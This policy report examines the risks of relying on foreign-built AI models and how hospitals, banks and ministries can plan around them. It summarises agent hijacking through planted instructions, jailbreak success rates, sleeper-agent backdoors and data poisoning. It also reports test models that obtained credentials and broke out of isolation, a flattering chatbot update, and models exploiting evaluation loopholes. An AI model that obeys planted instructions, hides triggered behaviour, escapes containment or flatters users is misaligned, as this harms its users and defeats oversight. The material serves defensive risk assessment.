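Other explanations for the order also have little to do with allies. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models from other companies.

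Improvisation explains the events of 12 June better than those of the following months. By 26 June, officials had found a way to restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. In September, officials had no reported jailbreak to respond to. The official quoted by Politico described American review before sharing as the policy for "every new frontier model". By then, the emergency measure had become more like a regular system in which the US government and American companies get access first.

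There is still fairly little evidence of a lasting power over allies. The June controls ended in under three weeks, and the White House reversed the September request in about the same time. None of these episodes involved withdrawing an established model or singling out an allied country for long-term exclusion. In each case, one government's decision made the newest models disappear or arrive late, with little or no notice. A dependent country has reason to prepare for that even if it accepts Christakis's account of the motives, because an improvised shutdown is as disruptive as a planned one and harder to predict.

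Using this power can also drive foreign customers away from American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the shutdown led foreign customers to see American AI as a risk. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but Z.ai almost certainly trained its model beforehand, and foreign users were moving towards Chinese open-weight models well before June. Still, the threat of losing customers gives Washington a reason to keep any future shutdown short.

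If a region switched to Chinese suppliers, a foreign government would still have a say over its access. China requires every AI service offered to its public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Users abroad would keep any weights they had already downloaded, but they would have no right to the next version.

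## What can go wrong with a foreign-built model that keeps working?

A model that keeps working can do harm for months before anyone notices, whereas users notice at once when a model disappears. It may expose confidential text to a foreign government, give slanted answers, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email, or misbehave in situations that no one tested. Its provider may also change it after an institution has approved it.

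Running the model on local machines generally removes the problems that come from the service around the model, but leaves those in the weights.

### Exposure of data

The provider of a hosted model has to decrypt each prompt to run the model on it, so encryption protects the text only on its way there. Providers also often keep logs to look for abuse. An assistant with access to a ministry's mail and files reveals far more to the provider than a single question does.

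The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when they receive a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. A company that hosts AI models for customers probably counts as such a provider. To obtain the content of messages, the authorities generally need a judge's warrant, which the provider can contest. Separately, Congress authorised intelligence agencies in 2008 to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

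China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Its 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies want data for an investigation. A Chinese company has much less chance than an American one of resisting such a demand in court.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) accused DeepSeek's app of siphoning users' data to China. The committee campaigns against Chinese technology, but DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it stores data in China. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the app had also sent prompts to a Beijing affiliate of ByteDance without users' consent. American providers cannot fully guarantee privacy either. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

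These cases show that foreign companies hold the data and that foreign courts can override the companies' promises about it. None of the cases is evidence that either government has read a foreign institution's prompts, though both have legal powers that might allow it and would have reason to keep it secret.

An organisation can run an open-weight model locally without involving the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The two congressional committees that investigated the company accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, although their report otherwise warns against Chinese AI.

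The software around a model can open network connections, even though the weights cannot, so an agent with web access might put a confidential name into a search query. Ownership of the machines also matters, because a bank in Warsaw that runs Qwen on a rented American cloud avoids Chinese law but still has its data within reach of the CLOUD Act.

### Political slant and censorship

China's security assessment for public AI services covers political content. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the 2023 rules, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. A developer can comply by filtering the answers of its hosted service, by training the model to avoid certain subjects, or both. Users who run the model on their own computers avoid the filter, but any such training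 still affects the answers they get.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Many were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that China is known to censor. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of them and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Errors like this are harder for users to notice than refusals, because someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt the description.

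Regulation probably explains the gap between Chinese and American models, though Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot prove it. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot be the only cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested in a version that predates the rules, refused just 10 per cent of the questions.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing office, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In late 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This slant is therefore a larger problem for Singapore, where many people read Chinese, than for Mexico or Egypt. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but in their tests a model's country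 of origin mattered more than the language of the question.

Ratios can exaggerate the difference between DeepSeek's models and American ones. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

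A model can slant its answers in subtler ways than repeating a slogan. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese ones. All of them showed what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion, which includes steering answers on religion, culture and China's reputation. The slant persisted in versions that developers had altered to remove censorship. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence, funded the study. Because the method was qualitative, the study shows that the slant exists but not how common it is.

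Other researchers have had more success in removing censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested three large Chinese models whose honesty scores on censored topics were below 30 per cent. Simple changes to the prompt, such as first giving the model a few examples of frank answers, drew out much of what they had withheld. The company CTGT compared 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. Its results suggest that retraining can undo the censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, but CTGT itself makes the retrained models. These findings are compatible with Colville's, because a developer can check whether a model still refuses to answer but has to know a subject well to notice that an answer leans one way.

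American models also have slants. American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses Featured in Politico* (2025) describes popular chatbots, some of them American, that gave sanitised accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese state text in the training data may be the cause. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Two months later President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Both the American and Chinese governments now try to influence what models say, though the American order covers government purchases and China's rules apply to every service offered to the public.

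A test for party slogans also misses slants unrelated to the party. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested DeepSeek on more than 400 international crisis scenarios. Its preferences resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. A foreign ministry should want to know whether any model that helps draft its options has this tendency.

Institutions do not always know which model they are using. Qwen models were the basis for 39 per cent of the adapted models created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. The licences often let a company build on a model without disclosing which one it used. The American coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi.

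### Weak safeguards and insecure output

Jailbreaks are a problem for an organization such as a tax office if users can get its public chatbot to write malware. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim, because an AI agent reads an email or document containing an attacker's instructions and carries them out with the user's permissions.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American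 models.

Nine months later, a newer Chinese model did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks, all failed. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. A few weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either.

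The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, including classifiers, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any such safeguards. The results fairly represent what an institution gets if it downloads GLM-5.2 and adds nothing, but some of the gap between the American models and GLM-5.2 comes from the classifiers and not the models. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service and warns that results there could differ.

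The evaluators have interests of their own. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". According to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), a State Department official had said that summer that the government might publish its tests of Chinese models' politics to raise awareness of the risks.

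Politics also affects which results are published. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Reports resumed in July, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained to Lutnick that they no longer included results on censorship. Britain's AISI has less reason to promote American products, but it depends on American developers for early access to their models.

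CAISI's measurements still deserve to be taken seriously, though the gaps in what it publishes are more worrying than the numbers. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check its results on public benchmarks, but CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private. It also publishes results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

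Insecure code is harder to spot than a hijacked agent, because it often works normally until someone attacks it. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. When testers added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, but it said that the developers had probably not intended the effect, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

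CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so moving a model onto local machines would not have helped. Local operation can also weaken safeguards, because the institution loses the provider's filters and has to supply its own. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that well-meaning users can damage a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to reveal this. A health service that adapts an American or Chinese model to Swahili could end up with a less safe model than the one it tested.

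### Hidden behaviour

A model may behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, date or situation, called a trigger. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2024, models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training specifically against it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

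Someone other than the developer may have tampered with a model. American, Chinese and European developers all use text from the web, and strangers may have put some of it there to corrupt models. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and even the largest was far smaller than a frontier model. But the result suggests that a huge training set offers less protection than one might expect.

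Detection works best when investigators know roughly what to look for and can see inside the model. In March 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer of a hosted service can, and it failed. Institutions that download a model have a level of access between these two, because they get the weights but rarely the training data.

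In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight models. It needs access to the weights and works best when a trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that slightly lowers the quality of some code would be harder to catch. In the experiments on censored Chinese models, asking a model to classify its own answers was enough to detect many of its lies, but the researchers already knew which subjects the models would lie about.

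A clean test result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden trigger, for two reasons. First, tests cover only a tiny share of possible prompts. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a million random test prompts have only about one chance in a thousand of including it. Suppose experts put the chance of a hidden trigger at 5 per cent, and their tests would find one trigger in five and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still about 4 per cent. Second, a test may not resemble real use. Anyone who plants a trigger will choose one that testers are unlikely to try, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

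Any model could therefore have hidden behaviour, but that is not evidence that a particular one does. The House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged in April that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". In November, a joint report with the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) included the more cautious finding that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is also true of American models. CrowdStrike's Tibet result is perhaps the closest documented case in a released model, and it looks more like an accident than sabotage.

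Running a model locally does not remove a backdoor from its weights. An attacker who knows the trigger could still send it in an ordinary document. But an institution that runs the model itself can inspect the weights, and it knows that the model it tested is the one it is running. Users of a hosted service have to trust the provider on both points. In principle, a provider could serve a different model to one chosen customer.

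### Silent updates

An institution that approves a hosted model has tested the service only as it was at the time. The provider can later change the weights, filters, standing instructions or machines, often under the same product name. Many providers sell dated versions with fixed weights, but they eventually retire these versions, and the rest of the service can change before then.

The clearest examples come from American providers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's main tests, but the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, so OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August and September 2025, three technical faults made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers for weeks, although its weights had not changed. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with its new classifier, an institution that had approved the June version would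 have needed to test the model again.

The developer cannot silently update a model that runs locally, because the model changes only when someone installs a new version. Any known flaw also remains until then.

The table compares the two ways of running a model and separates what people have observed from what is only possible.

| Risk | Hosted access | Local operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
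| Exposure of data | The provider can read prompts, and its government may be able to demand them | The developer gets nothing; a foreign cloud company or an agent with web access can still expose data | Transfers abroad and a court order to keep deleted chats observed; intelligence use possible |
| Political slant | Comes from training, filters and standing instructions | The provider's filters and instructions go; slant from training remains | Observed repeatedly in Chinese models and sometimes in American ones |
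| Weak safeguards | The provider may add protection | The institution must add its own | Observed; varies widely between models |
| Insecure code | Remains | Remains | Observed in DeepSeek-R1, with political content making it worse |
| Hidden triggers | Remain; users cannot inspect the weights | Remain; users can inspect the weights | Shown in experiments; deliberate planting in a released frontier model possible |
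| Silent updates | Can happen at any time | Do not happen | Observed at American providers |

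## How can an institution use a foreign-built model at acceptable risk?

A hospital, bank or ministry can limit the risk of using a foreign-built model by deciding which tasks to give it, where it runs, which data and systems it can access, and what takes over when it fails. These decisions matter because the institution can rarely repair the model and cannot stop a foreign government from withdrawing it. The right choices depend on the task, even within one institution. A model that screens payments for fraud needs much more protection than a chatbot that helps write the staff newsletter.

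Financial regulators developed a method for making such decisions about other kinds of technology, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) adapts it to AI. Shelby points out that most AI rules and standards, including the EU's AI Act, are about whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A model can meet all those standards and still leave a service with nothing to fall back on if the provider withdraws the model.

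His AI Resilience Framework has five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service relies on.
2. Classify each component by how much the service needs it and how easily something else could replace it.
3. Set an impact tolerance for each service that covers wrong output as well as outages.
4. Provide a fallback, pay for it and rehearse it.
5. Add up the institution's dependence on each provider across all its services.

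Shelby wrote the framework for financial firms in Britain and the EU, but a hospital in Nairobi or a ministry in Tokyo could follow the same steps. It is still a proposal, and he illustrates it with invented cases, so nobody yet knows how well it works in practice. It also doesn't cover leaks of confidential data, which users of foreign-built models have to consider separately.

### Finding the dependencies

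An institution can best find the AI models it relies on by starting from a service, such as paying pensions or discharging patients, and working back to the software behind it. If it only lists its AI contracts, it will miss a lot. Shelby notes that AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or a team builds it into its own work without telling whoever keeps the list. The institution should therefore ask its software suppliers which models they use and which companies run them. Some suppliers will not want to answer, and the licences of many open-weight models let suppliers withhold this information.

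Each component then goes into one of three classes. It is substitutable if another model or provider could take over with reasonable effort. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example with staff or a simpler program doing the work. It is irreducible if the service stops without it. Shelby combines these classes with the component's importance to get four tiers.

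| Tier | Importance to the service | If the component fails | What the institution should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can replace it | Tell the board, plan an exit and work on making it replaceable |
| 2 | High | Another model, a simpler program or staff can take over | Set a tolerance for working without it and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can replace it | Limit its use and check that important services do not start to rely on it |
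| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

A component can change tier without anyone deciding that it should. In one of Shelby's cases, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions. It is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could answer all of them instead. If the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves closer to Tier 1. In another case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old program. This leaves a critical service with an irreducible component, which the firm could have avoided by keeping the old rules up to date.

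The fifth step identifies systems that would fail together. A single provider's model might run a customer assistant, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. The firm could manage without any one of these for a while, but if the model were withdrawn, they would all stop on the same day and the same staff would have to cover for all of them.

### Impact tolerance

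An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to a service that its operator considers acceptable. The operator should base it on the harm a disruption would cause to the people who use the service. A hospital might decide that emergency triage can do without its AI tool for ten minutes, appointment letters for five days and research summaries for a month. The American controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a service with a shorter tolerance than that needs a backup ready.

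Financial firms in Britain already have to plan this way, as Shelby explains. They must identify their important services, set a tolerance for each, list what each depends on and show that they could stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" disruption. The transition period for these rules ended in 2025. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and supervise outside suppliers. Both sets of rules cover AI that supports a financial service, although neither is specifically about AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said repeatedly that it does not intend to write AI-specific rules.

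Regulators can also see how many banks rely on the same model, which individual firms cannot. Since 2023 the British Treasury has been able to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. Regulators can then impose rules on these suppliers directly. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among them. Designation could make an American provider better prepared for a technical failure, but it could not exempt the provider from an order by its own government.

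A tolerance measured only in hours of downtime does not cover the failures that Shelby considers most typical of AI. Suppose a bank starts lending to a new group of customers, and its credit model was trained on data from few people like them. The model still scores every application on time, so the monitoring screens show no problem, but more and more of the scores are wrong. The bank therefore also needs to set a limit on errors in advance.

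It can check for such errors with a canary set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers that staff run through the model regularly. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a model normally gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, and a fault raises this to 5 per cent. In a set of 100 cases, the expected number of errors rises from two to five, but a model without the fault would also make five or more errors about one time in twenty. With 1,000 cases, the expected number rises from 20 to 50, and a model without the fault would almost never make that many errors.

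Canary sets also work with hosted models, since they require only the model's answers. But Shelby acknowledges that monitoring a model through an outside provider's interface is much harder, because the institution cannot see inside the model and the version may change without notice.

### Where the model should run

For each task, the institution should separately estimate the harm from a leak, an outage, and wrong or hostile output, such as a reply that follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The harm from a leak largely determines where the model can run. The harm from an outage determines how good the fallback has to be, and the harm from bad output determines how much the model may do before a person checks its work.

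There are four main ways to run a foreign-built model:

- Hosted access gives an institution the newest models with the least effort, but the provider can read the prompts and can end the service.
- A regional cloud runs the model in a data centre in the user's own region. How much protection this gives depends on who owns the cloud and who holds the weights.
- Some developers license a closed model to run on a customer's own machines, which the customer can cut off from the internet. The data stays inside, but the licence may expire, and export controls could block the next version. The customer should also ask whether the software stops working when it cannot contact the developer.
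- Open weights run locally give the institution the most control and the most work, since it has to provide the computers, the security and the safeguards itself.

The next table gives illustrative ratings and a reasonable starting point for six tasks. A real institution would have to make its own estimates.

| Task | Outage | Leak | Wrong or hostile output | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
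| Drafting a ministry's public web pages | Minor | Minor | Minor, since an editor reads them | Hosted access |
| Answering routine letters to a tax office | Serious after some days | Serious | Moderate | Open weights on a locally owned regional cloud |
| Summarising patient records | Moderate | Severe | Severe | Open weights run locally, with a doctor checking the summary |
| Screening a bank's payments for fraud | Severe within hours | Severe | Severe | A licensed or open-weight model on the bank's machines, with the old rules program ready |
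| Analysing intelligence reports | Moderate | Severe | Severe | A licensed or open-weight model on isolated machines |
| Finding flaws in published software | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Hosted access to the strongest model available |

The ratings can conflict. A hospital may want a local model to protect its patients' privacy and a hosted one because it makes fewer mistakes. Sometimes it can split the task. A doctor could ask the hosted model a general question about a rare disease and use the local one for the patient's file. Even with the name removed from a file, a rare diagnosis and a home town may be enough to identify the patient.

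A model's nationality alone is a poor guide to where it can run safely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 letter to the US government from the Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The signatories accept stricter purchasing rules for models that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or operates remotely. They oppose such rules for public weights that someone runs domestically, unless there is continuing foreign control, remote access or exposure of data. They had a commercial interest, because many start-ups build on open-weight models. The distinction is sound for leaks and withdrawal, but slanted answers and hidden behaviour can come with the weights.

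### Europe's proposed sovereignty levels

Public bodies in the EU may eventually have to follow a common standard for part of this choice. The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June 2026 to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the proposal's most consequential part is a framework of four "Union assurance levels" that would apply to most cloud providers serving the public sector.

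Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises what each level requires. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, Blancato (2026) works out which levels the big American cloud companies could reach.

| Level | Main requirement | Could an American cloud company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | The provider can demonstrate its independence from non-EU countries | Possibly, through a "sovereign cloud" that a European partner majority-owns |
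| 3 | The provider meets EU criteria on ownership, control and staff | Only if the Commission makes an exception for its country |
| 4 | The supply chain is fully transparent and under EU control, with no interference from outside | No |

Blancato expects only about 1 per cent of public-sector data to need level 4, mainly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Each member state would assess its own risks and decide which level each part of its public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission would issue guidance and keep a central register of approved services. Blancato warns that American companies could still win contracts in the more lenient countries.

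Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the proposed act treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem, and that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The act also would not require public bodies to buy European. Blancato attributes this to fear of American retaliation, and notes that France wants a European preference while Germany favours a more open approach.

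The levels rate cloud services, so a high level would not show that the model running on the cloud gives accurate answers. Level 1 also would not have preserved access to Fable 5 in June. A public body would get much more protection from a level 3 cloud running open weights that the body had already stored.

The Act is not yet law. Parliament had a report on it by 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) describes the report's amendments, which the full Parliament can still reject. Public authorities would have to justify choosing closed software over open source, and the rules for private firms would move closer to those for the public sector. The Council, which represents national governments, is still working on its own amendments. Inside Global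 Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main disputes when the two sides negotiate. A hospital choosing a cloud today therefore cannot rely on the levels as they stand, but it can ask any supplier the same questions about ownership, location and outside interference.

### Testing before adoption

The developer's published test scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular office. An institution needs a test set taken from its own work, in the languages its staff and clients use. A few hundred old cases with known outcomes are a good start, as long as they include difficult ones. The institution should compare the model's results with those of its current process, since a model that makes mistakes may still make fewer than overworked staff do.

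The same prompt can produce different answers on different days, so staff should run each important test case several times. They should also simulate attacks, for example by hiding a harmless instruction in a document, such as adding a particular word to the reply, and checking whether the model follows it. They should test the complete service, with its filters, documents and connections to other software, because changing any of these can change the result. A model that passes these tests may still have hidden behaviour, so a good result does not justify giving it unrestricted access.

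Approval should apply only to the version that staff tested. With a hosted model, the institution should ask the provider for a dated version and its planned retirement date. With open weights, it can record a digital fingerprint of the files to detect later changes. When a new version arrives, the institution can test both versions on the same cases and keep the old one until the new one passes. Security fixes should move faster than other updates, since a long delay leaves a known flaw in place.

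### Containment and human approval

Containment means limits on what an AI system can reach and do, enforced by the systems around it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a containment failure at OpenAI in July 2026. Several of the company's models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue", but better isolation would have stopped the models under either description.

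Written instructions are a weak barrier because a model can misread them and an attacker can supply different ones. Withholding a password from the model is a more reliable way to limit what it can do. Explicit written limits are still worth setting, and Moonshot advises developers to do so for its Kimi K3 model, which it warns may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous.

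Woodward and Rogoyski recommend four measures that any organisation can use on its own systems. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to arrange appointments:

- Narrow credentials let the agent read the calendar and propose a time, but do not let it open prescriptions or payroll. They can also expire after an hour, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.
- A segmented network keeps the agent's machine away from scanners and patient monitors, and lets it connect only to the few addresses it needs.
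- Logs record what the agent read, what it did and which version of the model was running. They should raise an alarm if the agent suddenly opens a thousand files.
- Revocable permissions let staff stop the agent at once, using a control that the agent itself cannot change.

The hospital should test these limits as well as the model, for example by asking a security team to try to reach the prescription system with the agent's credentials. It should also set limits on its fallback model, which might otherwise go into service in an emergency with far too much access.

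A person should approve each action that is hard to undo, such as sending money or changing a dose. This is difficult when the volume is high. An office that sends 20,000 letters a day would need about 21 full-time clerks to look at each letter for just 30 seconds, and they would probably stop reading carefully within a few hours. It makes more sense for people to approve every letter that refuses a benefit or demands payment, and to check a random sample of the rest. The reviewers also need the original file, because a fluent letter can still get the facts wrong.

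### Suppliers, contracts and rehearsed switching

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep one open-weight model as a fallback. Ideally the models should run in data centres in the user's country. For security-critical work, they recommend regularly testing the switch from the hosted model to the local one.

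Two suppliers are independent only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. In June, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds both lost Fable 5, so having accounts at both companies did not help customers keep access to that model. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of a long outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both have one in the same year is 0.25 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a government order that stops both, the risk of losing both is at least eight times as high, and the order would stop them on the same day.

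The advice to use models from different countries is hard to follow, because in practice it means one American and one Chinese supplier, and many ministries could not send their data to a hosted Chinese service. They could instead use two American suppliers and keep a Chinese open-weight model on local machines. The June controls applied to one company, so a second American supplier would have been enough. A broader order could stop both American suppliers, leaving only the local model.

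A supplier's financial trouble can threaten supply, as government action can. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading AI companies as commercially fragile because they spend far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. They think a buyer would probably take over a failing company, but the new owner might raise prices or drop products. Having a second supplier helps in that case too, even if both suppliers are American.

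The institution should keep the fallback model's weights on its own storage. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights. A site that offers a model today may have to remove it later, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies and enough computers to run them. Without those computers, the institution might have to wait for rented machines during an outage and couldn't use its copy in the meantime.

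Contracts can help with ordinary changes. A good contract requires the provider to give notice before it retires a version, alters its filters or raises the price, and gives the customer time to move. It should also specify how long the provider keeps prompts, and let the customer take its own data and settings elsewhere. A single clinic has little power to negotiate such terms, but a health ministry buying for all its hospitals has more. No contract can oblige a provider to disobey its own government. If that government intervenes, the most a customer can reasonably ask for is immediate warning and its money back.

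Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the institution's programs and the model, so that technicians can change providers without rewriting everything. The institution then has to avoid some features that only one provider offers. Even with this layer, instructions written for one model often work less well with another, so staff should run the whole test set on the fallback model before they need it.

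In Shelby's view, a fallback plan without staff or money does not count. Many institutions say that people will take over if the AI fails, which works only if enough of those people are still employed, remember how to do the job and practise it. The simplest test is to turn off the main model on an ordinary working day and measure how long the switch to the fallback takes, how much work gets done and how many mistakes appear. Users should know that the switch has happened, unlike the programmers whose tools switched to other models without notice in June.

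A small institution may not be able to afford three arrangements for every task. It can reserve them for services that can tolerate only a short interruption, share a fallback with similar institutions, or keep a manual procedure in place of a third model. On cost, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that price changes, new releases and withdrawals have already led many organisations to use several suppliers. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

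### A hypothetical outage of 18 days

Suppose an office receives and answers 20,000 letters every day using a hosted model, and the provider withdraws the model for 18 days. With no fallback, the backlog reaches 360,000 letters. A fallback that handles 70 per cent of the work leaves 6,000 letters unanswered each day, so the backlog reaches 108,000.

After the model returns, the office can answer 2,000 letters a day more than it receives.

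| | No fallback | Fallback handles 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog after 18 days | 360,000 letters | 108,000 letters |
| Time to clear it | 180 days | 54 days |
| Longest wait for an answer | 18 days | 5.4 days |

The last row assumes that the office answers letters in the order they arrive and normally answers them the same day. The longest wait is then the length of the outage multiplied by the share of the work that the fallback cannot handle. An institution can therefore use its impact tolerance to calculate how much work the fallback must handle. If nobody should wait more than ten days, the 70 per cent fallback is good enough. If the limit is three days, the fallback must handle about 83 per cent of the letters.

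Doubling the spare capacity to 4,000 letters a day would cut the clearing times to 90 and 27 days, but it would not shorten the longest wait, because the people who wait longest wrote during the outage. Spare capacity matters more if the model might become unavailable again, because an office that needs 180 days to recover has a fair chance of still being behind when the next outage begins.

If fewer than 14,000 of each day's letters are urgent, the fallback can answer all of those on time by taking them first and leaving the others for later. To do this, the institution needs a way to recognise urgent letters without the missing model.

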